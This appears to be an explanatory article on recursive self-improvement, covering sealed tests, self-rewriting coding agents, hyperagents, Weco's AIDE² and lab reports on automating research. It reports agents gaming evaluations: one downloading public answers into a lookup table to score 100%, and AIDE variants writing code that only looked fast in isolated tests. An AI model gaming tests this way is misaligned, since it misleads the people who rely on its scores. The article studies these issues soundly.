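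An agent can still commit to an easy test, so the company needs a separate sealed test that the trainer did not choose. It could draw 500 recent customer questions at random and use them once, after the agent has submitted its final model. The score would have a standard error of at most 2.2 points, and selection would not inflate it. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam* (2026), a benchmark of 29 research tasks, shows how to follow progress on a hidden test without revealing the results to the agent. Whenever an agent gets a new best development score, the benchmark also scores that submission on the hidden test. In one example, the hidden score fell when the development score rose.

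A separate test set can show how much of a gain on the development problems carries over to other problems. Du and colleagues asked several models to write a program that helps a small language model solve competition mathematics problems. The program from their untrained base model raised accuracy by 7.8 points on the development problems but only 3.3 points on problems from other years. In the agentic data engineering experiments, too, only the held-out tests showed that some later gains did not carry over.

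The answers to a sealed test must also be unavailable elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the published record on 11. When they read the code, they had doubts about five of those results. On one set of questions about financial reports, an agent had downloaded the answers from a public website and built a table to look them up. It scored 100%, compared with a previous record of 78%.

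People should check a random sample of any answers an AI writes. If a reviewer finds no mistakes in 100 sampled answers, the error rate is probably below 3%. That is accurate enough to detect a 12-point improvement, but not to decide between two models one point apart.

These precautions do not protect against a test that measures the wrong thing. If the judge for every test overrates long answers, even the check with a new agent would not reveal the problem, because "write longer answers" is a very short description and would raise the score again. The company therefore has to choose the measure itself, or compare the trainer's measure with something the trainer doesn't control, such as how many customers call back about the same bill.

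## Whether the trained model becomes a better trainer

In almost all the experiments so far, the trainer did not change. Athanor's agents turned a base model into an assistant, but the assistant did not then train anything. If it had trained a model better than the agents trained it, that could have been the start of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each AI system builds a more capable successor. People also use the term for much weaker results, including a single successful upgrade.

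### A test for compounding

Suppose a trainer T₀ produces a new trainer T₁. Write gain(T, X, B) for the improvement that T makes when it starts from a system X and spends a budget B. Two different things could then be true of T₁:

```
one round of improvement:   score( T₁ ) > score( T₀ )
compounding:                gain( T₁, X, B ) > gain( T₀, X, B )
```

A test for compounding has to check the second line. Both trainers must start from the same system, because the easiest improvements tend to come first, which leaves harder ones for a trainer that starts later. They must also have the same budget, since T₁ could otherwise win just by running more experiments.

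Progress can still slow down when every trainer passes this test. Suppose each round makes the trainer p times as productive but also makes the next improvement d times as hard to find:

```
gain in round k = first gain × ( p / d )^(k − 1)
```

With a first gain of 5 points, p = 1.2 and d = 1.3, the next two gains are 4.6 and 4.3 points, so progress slows even though each trainer is better than the one before. If d is 1.1 instead, the gains grow to 5.5 and 6.0 points.

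There is reason to expect d to be above 1. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point to a long-standing trend of diminishing returns as research spending accumulates. They work at Weco AI, which builds research agents, and they propose a version of the compounding test called the ignition test. Under this test, an improved agent should take over the job of improving agents only if it does that job better than the agent that produced it.

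### Why a higher score does not settle it

A score measures how well a system does its tasks, but improving a system may take other skills. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that gets better at writing poetry without necessarily getting better at modifying its own code.

The two skills should be closer in programming, because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* on coding agents that rewrite their own code. Each rewritten copy is a child of the agent that wrote it, so a run produces a family tree. They compared each agent's score on programming problems with the best score among its descendants. In two earlier systems of this kind, the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44, so an agent's score accounted for only 7% to 20% of the variation in its descendants'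 best scores.

These correlations are a rough guide. A child inherits most of its parent's code, so their scores would be similar even if scoring well had nothing to do with rewriting well, which raises the correlation. Testing agents on only a few problems adds noise, which lowers the correlation.

Wang and colleagues used a different guide to decide which agents should have more children. They pooled the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

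```
promise of agent a = problems solved by a and its descendants / problems they attempted
```

This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on one benchmark and 0.63 on another, after the researchers removed the test results most closely tied to that descendant. The agent found using the estimate solved 34 of 60 problems (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the earlier systems. The reduction in computing was larger, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, though some of it came from running tests and rewrites at the same time.

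### An archive of agents that rewrite themselves

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The child then takes the benchmark. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

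Over 80 rounds, this raised the score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing a few lines of a file and replacing a short passage, whereas the first agent had to handle whole files. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best.

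The gains carried over to unseen tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The improved code also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using that model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

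These results don't show whether later agents were better at rewriting. One of the controls provides some evidence. In it, the original agent rewrote every agent, including the later ones. The agents it produced improved early, but the gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook them. That suggests the later agents did rewrite better than the first. The comparison held the number of rounds equal but not the amount of computing, and an agent that makes several attempts at a problem uses more computing than one that makes a single attempt.

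Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the changes with its parameters frozen, so the system did not train any model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave training to future work because it would take so much computing.

### Improving the part that does the improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine also contains a fixed procedure, written by people, that turns an agent's test results into an instruction about what to improve. *Hyperagents* removes this procedure. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the program. The rewriting part can also rewrite itself.

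Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran hyperagents for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The rewriting part stayed fixed from then on and had 50 attempts to produce a better marker. The gain is the best marker's agreement with expert marks minus the starting marker's. The table gives the median gain across five runs, in percentage points.

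| What came from the earlier tasks | Gain after 50 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Only the task-solving part | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Only the rewriting part | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Both parts | 63 | 54 to 63 |

Comparing the first and third rows comes very close to the compounding test. The improved descendant of the original rewriter did far better than the original when both began with the same task-solving part, had the same number of attempts and worked on a subject new to them.

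The size of the gap is misleading, though. The original marker scored zero because it did not return its marks in the required format, so much of the gain may come from fixing the format. In a longer experiment of 200 attempts, where the rewriting part could keep changing, hyperagents that began with the improved program made faster progress early on. They eventually reached 64%, compared with 61% for those that began with the original, and the difference was not statistically significant.

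The hyperagents mostly learned to keep good records. They built a log of scores from earlier versions and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one case, a rewritten paper reviewer began accepting 94% of papers. The hyperagent noted that the last change had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. These habits are useful for any subject, which may be why they transferred. By contrast, agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the first two tasks gained nothing on the third.

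Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language models were frozen here too, and people chose the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

### Eight days of rewriting at Weco

Weco announced its own system, AIDE², in July 2026 and published the details in September. In AIDE², Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, rewrites a second agent. The production agent runs on Claude Opus 4.7. The second agent starts as AIDE₀, a simple research agent that edits programs to raise a score and runs on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

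In each round, the rewriter reads the earlier versions and their grades and changes the code of the best one. The new version works through a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent design, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. Its grade is the average score of its solutions on data it never saw. If that grade is the highest so far, the rewriter edits this version next.

The rewriter made 99 proposals in eight days, and seven set a new high. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. Seven new highs are weak evidence of the sustained trend that Srikanth and colleagues claim. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives a formula by which 99 proposals no better than the original would set 4.2 new highs on average by luck. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3.

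The held-out tests are much better evidence. The final version, AIDE₈₅, matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, covering programming contests, Kaggle competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model. Some of the largest gains came on the weather task, which was unlike anything in the selection set. An earlier version, AIDE₄₇, did better than AIDE₈₅ on two of the four benchmarks.

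AIDE₀ always built on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. AIDE₈₅ spreads its attempts over five strategies, and every five steps it tries its best solution under a different strategy. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. The budget was in dollars, so shorter prompts could leave money for more attempts. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but it never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs.

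AIDE₈₅ also cheated less than AIDE₀ on a separate set of 38 cases, where agents could write code that looked fast in an isolated test but lost that advantage in real use. Its cheating rate was 32%, compared with 55% for AIDE₀ and 39% for the production agent. The difference between AIDE₈₅ and the production agent is only about three cases.

The eight-day run could not test for compounding because the production agent did all the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the ignition test separately. They had AIDE₄₇ and the production agent each rewrite AIDE₄₇ in three runs of 50 rounds. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE₄₇ and 0.782 for the production agent.

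Srikanth and colleagues call this inconclusive, and three runs each are too few to conclude more. If final grades typically vary by 0.01 from run to run, the standard error of the difference is 0.008, four times the gap they measured. AIDE₄₇ reached its final level in about 20 rounds, however, compared with 40 for the production agent. That would be an advantage if it held up in more runs, but Srikanth and colleagues say running enough of them would be prohibitively expensive.

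### From rewritten code to trained models

All three systems rewrote the program around a language model. Training a better model is slower and costs more than rewriting that program, and there is less evidence about whether the gains compound. In RSIBench-Data, an agent built on Kimi K2.6 tried to train another copy of Kimi K2.6 and found no data that improved the copy.

Half of the comparison comes from successive commercial models, which have improved at training tasks. On PostTrainBench, the score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled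 person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Newer models are therefore better at some of the work of training when they start from the same point. This improvement would compound only if the older models were also the reason the newer ones are better. People directed the development of these models, and Anthropic's figures do not show how much of the improvement came from the help of earlier versions of Claude and how much came from new ideas, data and computing power.

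### How much of the work developers have handed over

Developers' reports on their own research show how large that help might be. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

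In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

Training a model takes judgement as well as coding, and Anthropic tested this using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Claude models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which also had access to the session's outcome, judged whether the proposed step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's step was judged better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favours the models, because it chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. The improvement between models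 is more informative than either figure, since both were tested on the same moments.

Anthropic later reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. The figure was for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Leading is the second-highest of six levels, which range from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any category that Anthropic measured. These shares cover all kinds of research and engineering, so they do not show how many decisions about training recipes Claude made.

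OpenAI had set September 2026 as its target for an automated "research intern". That month it published an account of how AI was speeding up its research. Pistillo and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents' total running time far exceeds people's working time, and that people still set the higher-level directions. Both would be true of a large group of interns working on problems that somebody else chose. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human researcher's workday. This measures how long the agents work, which could be a long time even if they work badly.

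*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a smaller project, in which a team at the Zhongguancun Academy and its sister institute in China trained a language model with 7.4 billion parameters from scratch. Agents took part throughout, from processing the data to deploying the model. Nine of the main contributors then rated how independently the agents had worked on each type of task. They gave higher ratings for running experiments, monitoring and deployment than for designing the architecture and the learning algorithm, which depended more on human judgement. The sample is small and the contributors were rating their own project, but the pattern fits AI4AI-Bench, where about half of the agents' submissions changed only how a run was carried out.

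### Whether progress has sped up

If AI help were compounding, a developer's progress should eventually speed up. Google DeepMind looked for this in its own work and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant acceleration, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article from the news site Decrypt. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

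In an interview published at the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. This seems to contradict the October finding, but they could both be true if each advance is harder to find than the last and AI help offsets the added difficulty. Progress would then be steady only because of that help, which is the case where p equals d in the formula above. The November statement is weaker evidence than the October finding, though, because it is an executive's judgement and the finding rests on measurements.

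Outside measurements do show acceleration. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-based tasks. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as a doubling every seven months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

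Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that links this more directly to AI research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems inside the company were probably contributing. We would expect a compounding loop to produce this speedup, but the finding doesn't test for compounding because the budget has not stayed the same. More computing and more staff could also explain the faster progress.

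### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that the loop exists. One of them, Yang, quoted in the German news magazine Der Spiegel (2026), points out that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. Yang also thinks that AI is not good enough at judging its own results. An AI that can't tell whether its new version is better may get stuck after the first round.

Anthropic replies that most progress in AI does not depend on brilliant choices. Developers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. If people choose the directions and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research. Anthropic also thinks research judgement may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

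This is a good argument that AI makes researchers more productive. It is less convincing as an argument that the gains compound, because people's attention then becomes the bottleneck. In Anthropic's own weak-to-strong experiment, the only meaningful work left to people was setting the direction and writing the scoring rubric, which the agents needed to tell good methods from bad ones.

Computing power is another limit. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

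```
speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − s) + s / f )
```

If researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs, and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up that other work further can't take the project past twice its original speed. Athanor's agents spent 3.6% of their 104 hours reasoning about results, so instant reasoning would have saved them less than four hours. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading researchers that a company with all the most brilliant people in the world, but a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than today's companies.

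However, a better trainer can loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment uses or the number of experiments it needs. AIDE₈₅'s shorter prompts reduced the compute per experiment on a small scale, as did Mythos Preview when it made a training program run 52 times as fast. It is unclear how far such savings extend to the largest training runs, because human engineers have already worked hard to make those efficient. Anthropic lists a shortage of chips or energy among the things that could stall progress.

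Most of the figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Weco tested its own system against its own product, and Anthropic used Claude to judge Claude's research decisions. Some companies have published evidence against their own interests. Google reported no speed-up, and Anthropic warned that its own figure for code was too high. Pistillo and colleagues object that companies disclose such figures voluntarily, at irregular intervals and using their own measures, which makes it hard to compare companies or follow a trend.

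When Claude leads 26% of the work overall, people might be involved in every project, or AI might already lead every step of a line of research. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level of automation for each type of task and to flag any line of research where AI leads every task.
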